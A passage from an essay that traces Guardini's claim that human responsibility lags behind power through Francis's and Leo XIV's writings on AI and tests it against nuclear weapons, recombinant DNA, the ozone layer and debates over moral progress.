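Hanby thinks that both left and right were too busy looking for the pope's opinions on climate science and capitalism to notice his criticism of how modern people understand reality. He traces that understanding to Francis Bacon, the seventeenth-century philosopher of science. Hanby takes Bacon's saying that knowledge is power to mean that modern scientists know nature *by* controlling it, and measure truth by whether they can predict or manipulate the result, rather than simply that knowledge is useful, as it is usually read. Truth then comes to mean whatever is technically possible. Since people can find the limits of what is possible only by trying to exceed the present ones, anyone who refuses to try seems irrational. This, he argues, is why people struggle to resist the idea that whatever can be done must be done.

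Hanby holds that the drive to control belongs to the structure of experimental reasoning, whatever the scientist's intentions, so this process does not require greed. Bacon, for example, promoted the new science in the name of charity. Hanby describes the result as a kind of fate. By 2015, he writes, a whole generation was taking part in a social experiment that no one controlled, with smartphones that nobody had known they wanted twenty years earlier. He thinks people still have some freedom, but he is less confident than Francis sometimes appears to be that the law can restrain technology.

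One of Hanby's examples is the definition of death. After doctors learned to prolong life artificially and to transplant organs, they adopted a new and controversial definition, and Hanby takes this as a sign that technical possibilities now govern what people think is true. But doctors, lawyers and philosophers have argued about brain death for more than half a century, because the ventilator raised the question of what death is, which is hardly a technical question.

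Hanby can point to the encyclical's remark that the scientific method is in itself a technique of mastery, and to its quotation from Guardini about nature as a cold body of facts. He reads the quotation as a hint about what nature itself has become in modern eyes. He admits that Francis pays less attention to that question than to how people know things, and that the letter sometimes reads as though the problem were mainly moral, a disordered desire to consume. Other passages are stronger evidence against his reading. Francis relies on a scientific consensus about the climate, and he says that biologists can teach us about living things when economic interests do not influence their research. This implies that money corrupts science from outside and that the method itself can be trusted.

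Hanby's interpretation also fits Guardini's earlier work better than his later work. In the third Como letter, Guardini traced the machine to abstract thinking, and he would have recognised much of Hanby's argument. By 1950 he was mainly concerned with people who refuse to answer for what they do. If the problem lies in the structure of scientific reasoning, training people's consciences will do little good, because they will still judge by the same idea of truth. Francis includes both explanations in the same chapter but does not fully connect them.

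Another complaint is that Guardini was friendlier to technology than the encyclical is. De Gaál supplies evidence for this, although he does not accuse Francis of misreading Guardini and presents the two as allies. He stresses that Guardini wanted more technology, in a more humane form. In de Gaál's view, people would need truthfulness, courage and trust to live well with it.

The difference comes partly from the choice of book, since Francis quotes only the darker book of 1950 and Guardini made his plea for more technology in the Como letters. Francis is also less hostile to technology than a list of his warnings would suggest. He finds beauty in aircraft and skyscrapers, and says that people with scientific gifts should be free to use them in the service of others. He gives a partial picture of Guardini rather than misrepresenting the passages he quotes, and a pope writing about the environment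 had no duty to summarise Guardini's whole work.

Guardini and Francis still disagree about what to do next. Guardini told young Catholics in the 1920s to go into industry and master it. Francis says that "we do need to slow down", and he asks some parts of the world to accept lower growth so that poorer regions can have more. Guardini was writing when hardly anyone thought that burning coal could change the climate, and he might have come to agree with Francis. Both men could welcome solar panels, and Francis wants renewable energy to replace fossil fuels. But Francis also expects rich countries to use less of everything, which Guardini recommended to individuals as a discipline but never proposed as an economic policy.

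## What changed when Francis and Leo XIV applied the diagnosis to AI?

In *Laudato si'*, Francis listed information technology as only one of several new human powers. Between 2023 and his death in April 2025, he applied the diagnosis to artificial intelligence several times, and in 2026 Leo XIV made AI the subject of an encyclical. Guardini had complained that people's character and sense of responsibility had not kept up with their power. Leo said their laws, oversight and politics had fallen behind as well.

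### Francis on AI, 2023 to 2025

*Laudate Deum* (2023) is a letter about the climate with only a few lines on AI. Francis writes that AI and other recent inventions start from the idea of a human being "with no limits", whose abilities technology can expand for ever. In this way, he says, the technocratic paradigm "monstrously feeds upon itself", presumably because people who gain one new power come to believe that they can remove the next limit too. He repeats his 2015 claim that human responsibility, values and conscience have lagged behind technology, and adds a motive, an obsession "to increase human power beyond anything imaginable". This may be true of people who hope to abolish death, but it probably isn't true of a hospital that buys software to read X-rays.

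Francis was more specific in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023), his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. AI systems might soon decide who gets a mortgage, a job or asylum, and he warns that the criteria may become unclear, that responsibility may be hidden and that producers may escape their obligations. Guardini had described neighbouring offices that seem to relieve one another of responsibility. Software can now serve as another such office in a bank, and the clerk who refuses a loan may not know the reason.

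In the same message, Francis says it is not enough to presume that designers will act ethically. He asks for bodies to examine the ethical questions and for a binding international treaty, which is much more than Guardini asked of lawmakers. He also keeps the training, which he calls "formation in responsibility". Cardinal Michael Czerny, who presented the message, said in Rome Reports' *Artificial intelligence* that even understanding AI takes an enormous effort, let alone understanding it well enough to exercise responsibility. The theologian Robert Gascoigne, in *Pope Francis' Critique of the 'Technocratic Paradigm'*, compares the message with Guardini's remark that man does not yet have power over his own power. The two are most alike where Francis warns that people who try to control everything risk "losing control over ourselves".

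In *An exciting and fearsome tool* (2024), his June address to the G7 leaders, Francis contrasts AI with a simple tool such as a knife, whose good use depends only on the person holding it. AI, he says, can adapt to its task and make choices independently of its user, so neither users nor programmers will fully control whether it does good. He distinguishes between choices, which a machine can make using criteria or statistics, and decisions, which require wisdom about what is at stake. Some judges, for example, use programs that predict whether a prisoner will offend again. Such a program may count an old parking fine against the prisoner, but it cannot allow for the possibility that he will change.

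Guardini defined power as including a will that directs it to a goal. In Francis's example, somebody still sets the goal, but the machine chooses some of the steps. By Guardini's reasoning, the people who started the machine or allowed its use are responsible for those steps too, even ones they didn't foresee. Francis adds that it is up to politicians to create the conditions in which people can use AI well.

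The last of these texts is the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a note of January 2025 that the Church's departments for doctrine and culture wrote and Francis approved. It states the diagnosis as a duty to make responsibility, values and conscience grow in proportion to the power that technology brings. It says that only human beings are moral agents, so people must be accountable at every stage of a decision made with AI, and those who follow a system's results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". This is hard on someone like a nurse whose hospital orders her to follow a program's advice, because she has delegated very little compared with the managers who bought the program.

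The two Vatican departments admit that people may lose some control over systems that learn independently. They say the fear that AI threatens human survival demands serious attention, but they consider the misuse of AI by malicious people more pressing. Guardini might have questioned that ranking, since he worried at least as much about unintended harm.

### One sentence from Guardini

*Magnifica Humanitas* has 225 paragraphs. Leo spends two chapters on the history and principles of Catholic social teaching, turns to technology and AI in the third, and then discusses truth, work, freedom and war. Throughout, he contrasts the biblical Tower of Babel, which people built to make a name for themselves, with the walls of Jerusalem, which Nehemiah rebuilt after the exile by giving each family a section.

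In paragraph 93, having just described the technocratic paradigm, Leo says that AI, robotics and biotechnology can serve people, but that their power can also spread the paradigm faster. He asks for "a new spiritual, ethical and political framework", remarks that more power is not necessarily better, and quotes Guardini's line that contemporary man has not been trained to use power well. Francis had cited Guardini's book eight times. Leo uses only this sentence and omits mass man, the cold body of facts and the desire for lordship. Almost anyone could accept the sentence on its own, but it does not include Guardini's explanation of why the training was missing.

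In the next paragraph Leo quotes another line from the 1970 speech in which Paul VI told the United Nations' food agency that man must dominate his domination. Paul VI warned there that scientific and economic progress will turn against man unless "authentic moral and social progress" comes with it. The word "social" is an important addition because Guardini and Francis stated the diagnosis in terms of things individuals have or lack, such as conscience, whereas social progress can also mean a new court or a better law. Without both moral and social progress, Leo says, people may end up "having more" without "being more", and others may judge them mainly by the results they produce.

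Leo also borrows Francis's line "Never has humanity had such power over itself." Francis was thinking of abilities such as biotechnology and knowledge of human DNA, with which some people can change or direct others. These are further powers that somebody has to govern. Guardini's "power over power" sounds similar but means something close to the opposite, the ability to govern power.

The quotation from Guardini appears only once in Leo's encyclical, but Anna Rowlands, a theologian who spoke when Leo presented the letter in May 2026, calls it a "spiritual diagnosis" that runs through the whole text (*Address by Anna Rowlands*, 2026). She includes the chapter on war, where Leo connects violence with impoverished relationships. She says he wants people to turn dominating power into shared power, and describes power as the capacity to cultivate the world together. This idea of power is closer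 to Hannah Arendt's than to Guardini's, because Guardini thought that even a chemist working alone has power. Guardini hoped for rulers who had mastered themselves, and he said much less about whether they should share their rule.

Sharing power brings back the danger Guardini called *Machtgefahr*, because when many people are involved in something, it is easy for none of them to answer for it. Nehemiah's method largely avoids this. The Bible lists the builders by name with the stretch of wall each repaired, so everyone would know who was responsible if a stretch fell down. Leo wants something similar for AI, with responsibility clearly defined at every stage from design to use.

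### Machines that are grown, and that have no conscience

In paragraph 98, Leo says that people "cultivate" current AI systems more than they build them. Engineers choose a large model's general structure and training data, then run software that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its answers improve. Nobody sets those numbers by hand, and inspecting them does not readily show how the model reached an answer. Leo concludes that even the designers have only a limited understanding of how their systems work. He asks for more scientific research and for moral and spiritual discernment.

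AI developers' limited understanding of their own models changes the diagnosis more than Leo acknowledges. Guardini contrasted the sailor at Lake Como with an engineer who understood his motor. AI developers have far more reach than that engineer, but they are more like the sailor in that they learn much of what a model will do by trying it. Guardini's remedy was to train people to rule themselves, but someone with perfect self-control may still not know how a model will behave. Part of what lags behind power is therefore knowledge, which research may supply.

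In paragraph 99, Leo writes that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and lack a moral conscience, since they do not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences. If he is right, people with underdeveloped consciences cannot rely on a machine to supply a better one. A model may give good moral advice, but the person who acts on it still has to judge whether it is good.

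Leo is surprisingly certain about this, given that he has just said nobody knows how these systems represent things internally. His certainty comes from a Catholic view of the person, not from inspecting models. In that view, understanding belongs to a living being with a body and relationships, who grows through choices, mistakes and forgiveness. Readers who think understanding depends on what a system can do will probably not be convinced.

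Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who leads a team studying the internal structure of models, spoke at the same presentation. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (2026), he agrees with Leo that AI models are grown and remain partly mysterious to those who train them. But he also reports finding evidence of introspection, and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He says he doesn't know what this means.

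An essay from the Social Science Research Council mentions Olah's remark and replies that "you cannot optimize your way to love", but Olah had not said that models love anyone. A state that functions like fear in a system may or may not be a feeling. The answer matters less to the diagnosis than it might seem, because the people who build and use a model would still be responsible for it even if it had feelings, just as an employer is responsible for what he tells his staff to do.

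### Law and oversight join the list

Leo gives his own version of the lag in paragraph 106, where he describes a "frequent imbalance" in which technology develops faster than the "awareness, norms, safeguards and institutions" people need to control it. Guardini's 1950 list of what lagged behind was responsibility, clear awareness and strong character. Francis's 2015 list was responsibility, values and conscience, and in the same paragraph he mentioned existing controls only as "superficial mechanisms". Of the four things Leo names, only awareness is entirely a matter of people's minds. Norms are partly a matter of conscience and partly of law, safeguards have to be designed and tested, and institutions need staff and money.

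Leo calls for robust laws, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who do not abdicate their responsibility. He writes that invoking ethics in the abstract is not enough, and that adopting AI more slowly may sometimes be a way of caring for people. Francis had also wanted laws, but Leo adds that their slowness is part of the problem.

This version is easier to test against evidence. Strength of character is hard to measure, but anyone can look up when a country passed its first law on AI and how many inspectors enforce it. The word "frequent" also makes the claim more modest, because it allows for cases in which the rules kept up. Elsewhere in the letter, Leo gives examples of institutions that have limited the abuse of power.

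In paragraph 107, Leo says that aligning AI systems with human values is not enough. People must also be able to debate those values in public and judge them by shared standards of social justice. Otherwise, he expects whoever controls AI to build in their own morality as an "invisible infrastructure". He says a more moral AI is inadequate if a few people determine its morality.

Suppose a company trains its model never to help with anything the founders consider cruel, and the founders happen to be right about cruelty. The model is then well aligned, and Guardini might have been fairly satisfied, since people with a conscience direct the power and are willing to answer for it. Leo would still object that nobody else had a say. Users cannot challenge rules they cannot see, and the founders may be wrong about the next question or sell the company to someone worse.

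Discussion could also make the rules worse. People in many countries use the same models, and they disagree about abortion, blasphemy and when to go to war. Later in the letter, Leo writes about universally valid truths that conscience must accept, so he does not think a majority can settle what is right. He wants shared standards of social justice to guide the discussion, but he doesn't explain who would choose them where people share none.

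Olah came close to agreeing with Leo here. He said that the character a model should have is more clearly a question for the humanities, religion, philosophy and society at large than for computer scientists. When he spoke of the character "we choose", he may have meant humanity by "we", but at present the companies make most of those choices.

### The heart that withers

Leo says in his introduction that the problem "is not limited to regulation", and when he calls for people to "disarm" AI, he says that merely regulating it is insufficient. In paragraph 129, he warns that if "power grows while the heart withers and human bonds fray", people will have built another Babel. He says the choice begins inside each person, and draws on Augustine's contrast between love of God and neighbour and a love that cares only for itself.

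This resembles Guardini's "progressive cooling of the heart", but it is a stronger claim than the one in paragraph 106. The lag described there can develop even if people stay as good as they ever were, whereas withering hearts mean that people are getting worse, and Leo suggests that technology may be helping to cause this. He fears that people who can get an answer at once will lose the desire to ask questions, and that people without close relationships who talk to a machine that imitates affection will gradually stop wanting human company. Both may well happen to some people, but he would need evidence from many users over several years to show that they are happening generally.

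Leo recommends training much like Guardini's for ordinary users. He says that teaching people about AI includes teaching them when they ought not to use it, and he wants adults to learn restraint and to protect the young from the promise of a perfect machine. A student who writes her own essay when a model could do it in seconds is practising power over power on a small scale. However, Leo's advice, like Francis's about warmer clothes, gives the least detail to the people who most need the training. He tells developers that every design choice reflects a vision of humanity and that they bear a particular ethical and spiritual responsibility, but he does not describe how the head of an AI laboratory would learn to bear it.

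### Has Leo completed the diagnosis or changed it?

Guardini's account needed legal safeguards, and Leo supplies them without giving up the claim about the heart. But Leo also changes what it would take to close the gap between power and responsibility. A country could meet every demand in paragraph 106 and still fail by Guardini's standard if its AI inspector signed forty approvals a day without reading them. Guardini would also worry less than Leo about a country that had thoroughly conscientious developers but no AI law.

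Olah's speech gives some support to Leo's version. He said that every frontier AI laboratory, including Anthropic, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He named the pressure to stay commercially viable and at the front of research, geopolitical pressure, and pride and ambition, and said these will always influence people, however sincere they are. Guardini could reply that asceticism is meant to cure pride and ambition. It would do less about the commercial pressure, because even a researcher free of pride needs a company that can pay him.

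Olah asked for weaker checks than Leo does. He wanted informed critics and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", whereas Leo wants laws and independent oversight. Unlike a critic, who can embarrass a company, an inspector with legal powers can stop it. Anthropic also stood to gain from the encyclical's presentation. According to the National Catholic Reporter (2026), Leo was the first pope to present an encyclical in person, and Olah, a 33-year-old atheist from the industry, sat among the cardinals and theologians. Still, Olah admitted to a gap of the kind Leo describes when he said that the world has no mechanism for sharing the gains of AI with poorer countries.

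Some conservatives distrust the institutions that Leo wants. The Daily Signal's *Pope Leo's Message in 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026) welcomes the letter but warns that centralised global regulation of AI would "almost surely become a tool of the powerful". It appeals to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves, and points out that executives from IBM and Microsoft signed an ethical statement at a Vatican conference in 2020. Francis praised that statement to the G7. An essay from the Acton Institute compares the temptation Leo describes with what the economist Friedrich Hayek called the fatal conceit, the belief that planners can know enough to design a society. Hayek was attacking socialist planning, so his argument applies to an AI regulator at least as well as to an AI company.

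Guardini would have understood this objection, because a regulator also holds power, and its officials need training too. Leo partly answers it by insisting on subsidiarity himself. He wants communities to be able to make choices and corrections, not just supervise after others have set the standards. The objection is stronger against the worldwide treaty that Francis wanted, though a village or a small country can do little by itself about a model that a company trains on another continent.

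Several religious writers treat the legal proposals as secondary. In a collection of faculty responses from Harvard Divinity School (2026), Raúl Zegarra says that for Leo the challenges of AI are ultimately anthropological, meaning that they concern what human beings are and how they want to live. In *'Magnifica Humanitas': Pope Leo Makes His Case for Authentic Humanism* (2026), the priest Raymond de Souza thinks Leo judged the common understanding of the human person to be so eroded that it needed philosophical repair first. First Things' *A Boomer, But An Augustinian* praises Leo for making clear that the City of God is a gift of grace, which no political initiative can achieve. Leo does say all this, but he also writes that a political system must not abdicate its responsibility, and the legal proposals can be useful without bringing about the City of God.

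Others found the letter too mild or too familiar. Giraud recalls in *Beyond Anti-Modernism and Techno-Optimism* that some observers had expected an "anti-AI Pope" before it came out. Giraud compares the letter with the work of the French Catholic novelist Georges Bernanos, who wrote in the 1940s that the main values of the civilisation of machines would be "obedience and irresponsibility", a fear very close to Guardini's. Evangelical Focus' *Pope Leo XIV's "Magnifica Humanitas"* observes that Leo's starting point, the technocratic paradigm, was not new. UnHerd reports traditionalist complaints that Leo is not radically anti-modern enough and too fond of the United Nations. But Fontana's survey of Catholic reactions, *Magnifica humanitas: the thousand interpretations and a language barrier* (2026), also quotes a commentator who called the letter "incisive and prophetic".

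In The Lamp's *We Have to Do It Ourselves*, the editor of a Catholic magazine makes the sharpest criticism of Leo's letter. He finds it "not compelling" and thinks a careful reader would see AI as a product like food dye, suited to the kind of regulation possible in the European Union. He says the letter would not give a programmer second thoughts about his industry or make a student wonder whether to let a model take his notes. He wishes Leo had at least restricted AI in Catholic schools. He concludes that lay people will have to do the work themselves by putting down their phones, reading more books, taking long walks and talking to one another.

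Leo says that AI must not be left to the moral vision of a few, and he asks people to learn when not to use it, so the comparison with food dye is unfair. But The Lamp's editor is right that Leo seldom tells particular people to give up particular things. Guardini thought people became fit to hold power through freely accepted sacrifice, and the editor's own programme is closer to that training than most of paragraph 106 is. The programme would be good for the people who followed it, but it would not restrain a company whose managers did not follow it.

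## Has moral responsibility lagged behind earlier technologies?

Leo's phrase "frequent imbalance" leaves open how often people have failed to keep up with the technology they had to control. Earlier technologies offer some evidence, but power and conscience can't be measured in the same unit. Engineers measure a bomb's power in tons of TNT, but nobody can say how much more conscience an officer needs when that power doubles. People who say that power has outgrown responsibility may also mean quite different things.

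### Speed, threshold and kind

Guardini states that responsibility and character "have not kept pace" with power. A historian can test this indirectly by finding out how long people took to bring a particular power under effective rules, and how much damage the power did before then.

Other writers mean that some powers pass a threshold where they require more care than people have, whether or not people are becoming more responsible. A trainee surgeon may improve every month and still be unfit to operate alone. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) places humanity's threshold at the first atomic explosion, in July 1945. He argues that from then on, people were a greater danger to their own future than nature was.

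A third claim is that new powers differ in kind from old ones and create duties that nobody has yet learned. The philosopher Hans Jonas (1973) begins *Technology and Responsibility* with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* praising human cleverness. The Greeks it describes wear away the earth with ploughs and net fish from the sea, but they cannot really harm either. Ethics therefore covered what people did to those near them, within a lifetime. Jonas thinks technology changed this by extending the effects of human action to the whole biosphere and to distant generations, so that someone could follow all the old rules without knowing that he owed anything to people born three hundred years later.

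Some Christians objected to the comparison of speeds for another reason. In his Gifford Lectures of the late 1940s, the Swiss Protestant theologian Emil Brunner calls it superficial to compare society to a boy whose body has grown faster than his mind. In his view, people wanted to master the world and owe their existence to nobody before they built the machines, so the machines did not catch them unprepared. His example is Robinson Crusoe, who is little better equipped than Odysseus but treats his island as a technical problem.

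Brunner is probably right that the desire came first, but responsibility can still lag behind, as his best example shows. He recalls that factories in Britain and Switzerland devastated the working population within a few decades, and that laws, trade unions and cooperatives then repaired much of the damage. In Britain, Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, but Parliament didn't appoint the first factory inspectors until 1833. By then, a child who had started work in the 1780s was over fifty, if still alive. Brunner's other example, that the Chinese kept gunpowder for fireworks because they despised war, is wrong, since Song dynasty armies threw gunpowder bombs at their enemies.

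### Nuclear weapons since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. The day after, President Truman ordered that no more bombs be dropped without his permission. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or more countries might have the bomb within about a decade, but only nine have it today. South Africa built six and took them apart. The world's stockpile peaked at around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has since fallen to about 12,000.

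For some thirty years governments added treaties and inspections while they dismantled weapons, which is not what one would expect if power had simply kept growing faster than responsibility. The trend has since worsened. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and *Stepping Back from the Brink*, Street's report for a disarmament charity, describes widespread modernisation of arsenals and a rapid erosion of arms control.

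The near misses are more worrying. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002. In November 1979, American officers mistook a tape of a training exercise for a Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. In 1995, Russian forces mistook a research rocket for a missile. The list is rather uneven, since it includes both a faulty chip and a ten-month standoff between India and Pakistan over Kashmir, but several of the incidents could easily have ended differently.

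Ord describes how, on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had no radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. It was over 45 degrees inside, and men were fainting from the carbon dioxide. The captain ordered the torpedo made ready, and the political officer agreed. On the three other submarines in the group, those two officers' consent would have been enough to fire. But Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the whole flotilla, happened to be on B-59. He refused and talked the captain into surfacing. The story relies heavily on what crew members remembered decades later, and Ord allows that the captain might not have fired anyway.

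Kennedy and Khrushchev did not want a war, but neither fully controlled the people who could start one. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) reports that Moscow had authorised all four submarines to launch without its approval. On the day of the confrontation, a Soviet general in Cuba also had an American spy plane shot down against Khrushchev's explicit orders.

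Guardini would have recognised Arkhipov as someone with power over his own power. Lewis and colleagues find that individuals prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol. Yet Arkhipov could refuse only because his rank gave him a veto. An equally conscientious officer could not have prevented a launch on a submarine where his consent was not required.

Eighty-one years without nuclear war are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the chance of such a war were one in a hundred each year, independently of other years, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be about 44 per cent. At one in twenty a year, it would be under 2 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against a very high annual risk, but it would not be surprising if the risk were one in a hundred, which few people would accept in a power station.

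The nuclear case therefore supports the threshold claim best. People have been more restrained than Guardini feared in 1950, but with nuclear weapons they may need to be restrained every time. Even routine handling has fallen short. In August 2007 an American bomber flew between two air bases with six nuclear-armed missiles, apparently without its crew knowing they were nuclear.

### Recombinant DNA

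Biologists did much better in the 1970s. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others publicly asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain kinds of recombinant DNA work, which joins genetic material from different species. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the research should proceed.

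They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the likely danger of each experiment. For riskier experiments, they wanted laboratories to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They also agreed to hold off on the most dangerous experiments. The American government turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as evidence grew that the work was safer than people had feared.

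The scientists stopped before anyone had been harmed, so Asilomar is good evidence against the view that people always take responsibility for a technology too late. It also resembles Jonas's recommendation, made at almost the same time, that people who cannot foresee the results of their actions should treat their ignorance as a reason for restraint.

But the conditions were unusually favourable. The power lay with a small group of people who mostly knew one another, relied on public grants, and gave up only a few months of work. They also left biological weapons off the agenda. The treaty banning those weapons came into force the month after the conference, while the Soviet government, which had signed it, was secretly building a huge programme that would use the new genetics. Because the scientists in California had scruples about this knowledge and the Soviet government had almost none,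 it would be meaningless to judge whether "humanity" as a whole was responsible enough for it.

### The ozone layer

Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases in refrigerators. CFCs were stable and did not burn, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that the gases would drift to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

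The Montreal Protocol at first required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but governments tightened it repeatedly. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and they have phased out nearly all the substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

How quickly people took responsibility depends on when one starts counting. They released CFCs for more than forty years before anyone saw the danger, but then took only thirteen more to agree on a treaty. For most of that time they lacked knowledge rather than conscience, since a man in 1955 could not have learned by examining his conscience that his shaving foam was a problem.

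Ozone depletion is also the best case for Jonas's view that new powers create new duties. A person using spray deodorant in Ohio was helping to raise the risk of skin cancer for Australians not yet born. Still, once Molina and Rowland had explained the chemistry, people did not need a new ethics to see that they should stop. The old rule against poisoning your neighbour's well already applied, though the harm was far more widespread. Jonas is more convincing when he says the new duties belong to public policy, because one person giving up spray cans would have achieved almost nothing.

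Phasing out CFCs also required little sacrifice. People kept their refrigerators, and the companies that made CFCs could sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, fought controls for years before supporting an international agreement. Francis cites the Montreal Protocol as a success in *Laudato si'*, but carbon dioxide has been far harder to control. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, and emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50 percent higher than they were then. Fossil fuels were more useful than CFCs and much harder to replace, so the same governments and a similar public conscience produced a very different result.

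### Has moral progress kept up?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the long run and that people have extended moral concern to more of those they once ignored. Murder rates in western Europe are at least ten times lower than in the late Middle Ages. Governments have abolished judicial torture and legal slavery. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu quote his estimate that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, not 100 million, if they had killed the same share of the population as typical tribal wars.

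If Pinker is broadly right, Guardini's account of declining character is wrong, or at least badly incomplete. Pinker also differs from Guardini on causes, giving much of the credit to effective states, trade, literacy and reasoned argument, which modern people developed further than anyone before them.

Leo accepts part of this. In paragraph 123 of *Magnifica Humanitas* he lists moral achievements, including the abolition of slavery. In paragraph 176, which Aleteia (2026) prints, he writes of moral criteria that "matured over time" and admits that the Church was slow to condemn slavery. According to the National Catholic Reporter, fifteenth-century popes explicitly authorised Portuguese rulers to enslave non-Christians, and Gregory XVI did not call the slave trade "inhuman" until 1839, 32 years after Britain had outlawed its own. Leo XIII issued his encyclical on abolition in 1888, the year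 Brazil became the last country in the Americas to free its slaves.

This history makes it hard to argue that people had better consciences when Europe was more Christian. Popes and kings had the power to enslave people across an ocean, and the Church, the institution best placed to teach them not to, helped them for a long time. The history also shows how slowly conscience can catch up with power, since enslaved people suffered for some four centuries before it did.

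Pinker's critics have challenged the figures for tribal societies, which come from a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. A few enormous wars also cause most war deaths, so several decades without one are weak evidence about whether another is coming. War and other organised violence killed more people in 2022 than in any year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The decline in murder and judicial cruelty is much better established.

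Persson and Savulescu accept that there are fewer wars, but reply that weapons are now so powerful that a single war could end life on Earth. This overstates what existing weapons could do, but the reasoning is sound, because halving the number of wars does not make people safer if each could kill a hundred times as many. They also question how deep the improvement is, citing Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s, where hatred between groups returned very quickly.

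Ord accepts nearly all of Pinker's account of moral progress. He says that people have widened the moral community to include women, children, the poor, foreigners and minorities, that they tolerate violence much less, and that reformers had to fight for these changes. He still thinks wisdom lags dangerously behind power. These views are consistent because his argument depends on a threshold, beyond which a power leaves no room for error. Moral progress is a strong objection to the claim that people have got worse and a fair one to the claim that power has grown faster than wisdom, but it is hardly an objection to the claim that some powers have passed that threshold.

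Kindness is also different from competence. A minister may care about foreigners and animals but have no idea what to do when an officer wakes him to say that missiles are on the way. Guardini was asking for training in this kind of competence, which Pinker's statistics do not measure.

### Anders and the limits of imagination

Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German-Jewish philosopher, made the same diagnosis without relying on Christianity. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), he says that people can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine. A person can repent of killing one man and perhaps imagine the deaths of ten, but killing a hundred thousand "causes no difficulties whatsoever". He concludes that the larger the deed, the weaker a person's inhibition against it.

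Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, quotes Anders's main book, which lists a gap between "knowledge and conscience" among several similar gaps. Anders says nobody is immune, whatever their rank. As Compact's *Gunther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* explains, he attributes the problem not to moral deformity but to ordinary limits on what people can contemplate, which used to be harmless. Guardini thought people had neglected something they could have learned, whereas Anders thought even a well-brought-up person would have the same trouble.

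Anders wants people to stretch their imagination and feelings until they can grasp what they are doing, and to have "the courage to be afraid". He also directly challenges the Catholic practice of examining one's conscience. He says an official in charge of atomic weapons who looked into his own soul would find nothing very wicked there. The official should instead examine his instruments and treat what they are built to do as if it were his own intention. Guardini could accept this, since he held people answerable for what they merely allow, but his advice on self-mastery makes the point much less plainly.

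Both men end up asking for power over power. Anders points out that destroying every bomb would not be enough, because people would still know how to make them. They would have to resolve never to use the weapon, even though they would always be able to.

Fear is a risky remedy. The captain of B-59 could imagine a nuclear war, and he wanted to fire because he thought one might already have started. Not everyone finds a hundred thousand deaths so hard to feel, either. Truman reportedly told his cabinet after Nagasaki that the thought of killing another hundred thousand people was too horrible. Anders also distrusted experts, who he thought were as incompetent as everyone else when it came to the end of the world. That distrust fits the bomb better than the ozone layer, which people would not have saved without two chemists.

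Dawsey objects from the left that Anders attributes to all human beings what may come from capitalism. A factory worker and the owner of an arms company may have equally limited imaginations, but only the owner profits from this. The objection resembles Francis's question about who holds the power.

### Jonas on the future

Jonas's new rule is to act so that the effects of one's action "are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He explains that older rules do not require this. Kant told people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow without contradiction, but a person can will without contradiction that people now should live splendidly and that humanity should then come to an end. Jonas thinks the duty to keep humanity going can come only from metaphysics.

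Jonas also sees a political problem. Governments answer to people who can vote and complain, but "the non-existent has no lobby". By the time our descendants can accuse us, we will be dead. Elections and courts are the safeguards that Guardini's account most obviously needed, but they do not solve this problem by themselves.

Jonas then admits that he is stuck. Modern science gave people their new powers and also, in his view, destroyed their confidence that any norm is objectively true. Fear can keep them from causing harms that would soon affect them, but not distant ones. He wonders whether any ethics can manage without the sacred, which forbids some things absolutely, and answers that ethics can no longer call on religion and must therefore rely on reason. Jonas delivered the paper to a congress of scholars of religion, some of whom presumably disagreed that religion was no longer available.

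### Changing human nature

Persson and Savulescu argue that for most of human history, people lived in small groups and could affect only their immediate surroundings. Human moral feelings evolved to suit those conditions, so people care most about those close to them and about the near future. Persson and Savulescu also argue that harming is easier than helping, because a life needs many things to stay in place and collapses when one is removed. Health workers needed ten years to eradicate smallpox, whereas terrorists could spread it through the world's airports far more quickly.

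They think moral teaching since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates has achieved little compared with technical progress. In their view, people must not only know what is good but also want it strongly enough to overcome selfishness and hostility to outsiders. So they recommend research into "moral bioenhancement", the use of drugs, genetics or other biological methods to increase altruism and the sense of justice. They concede that it is not imminent and may come too late.

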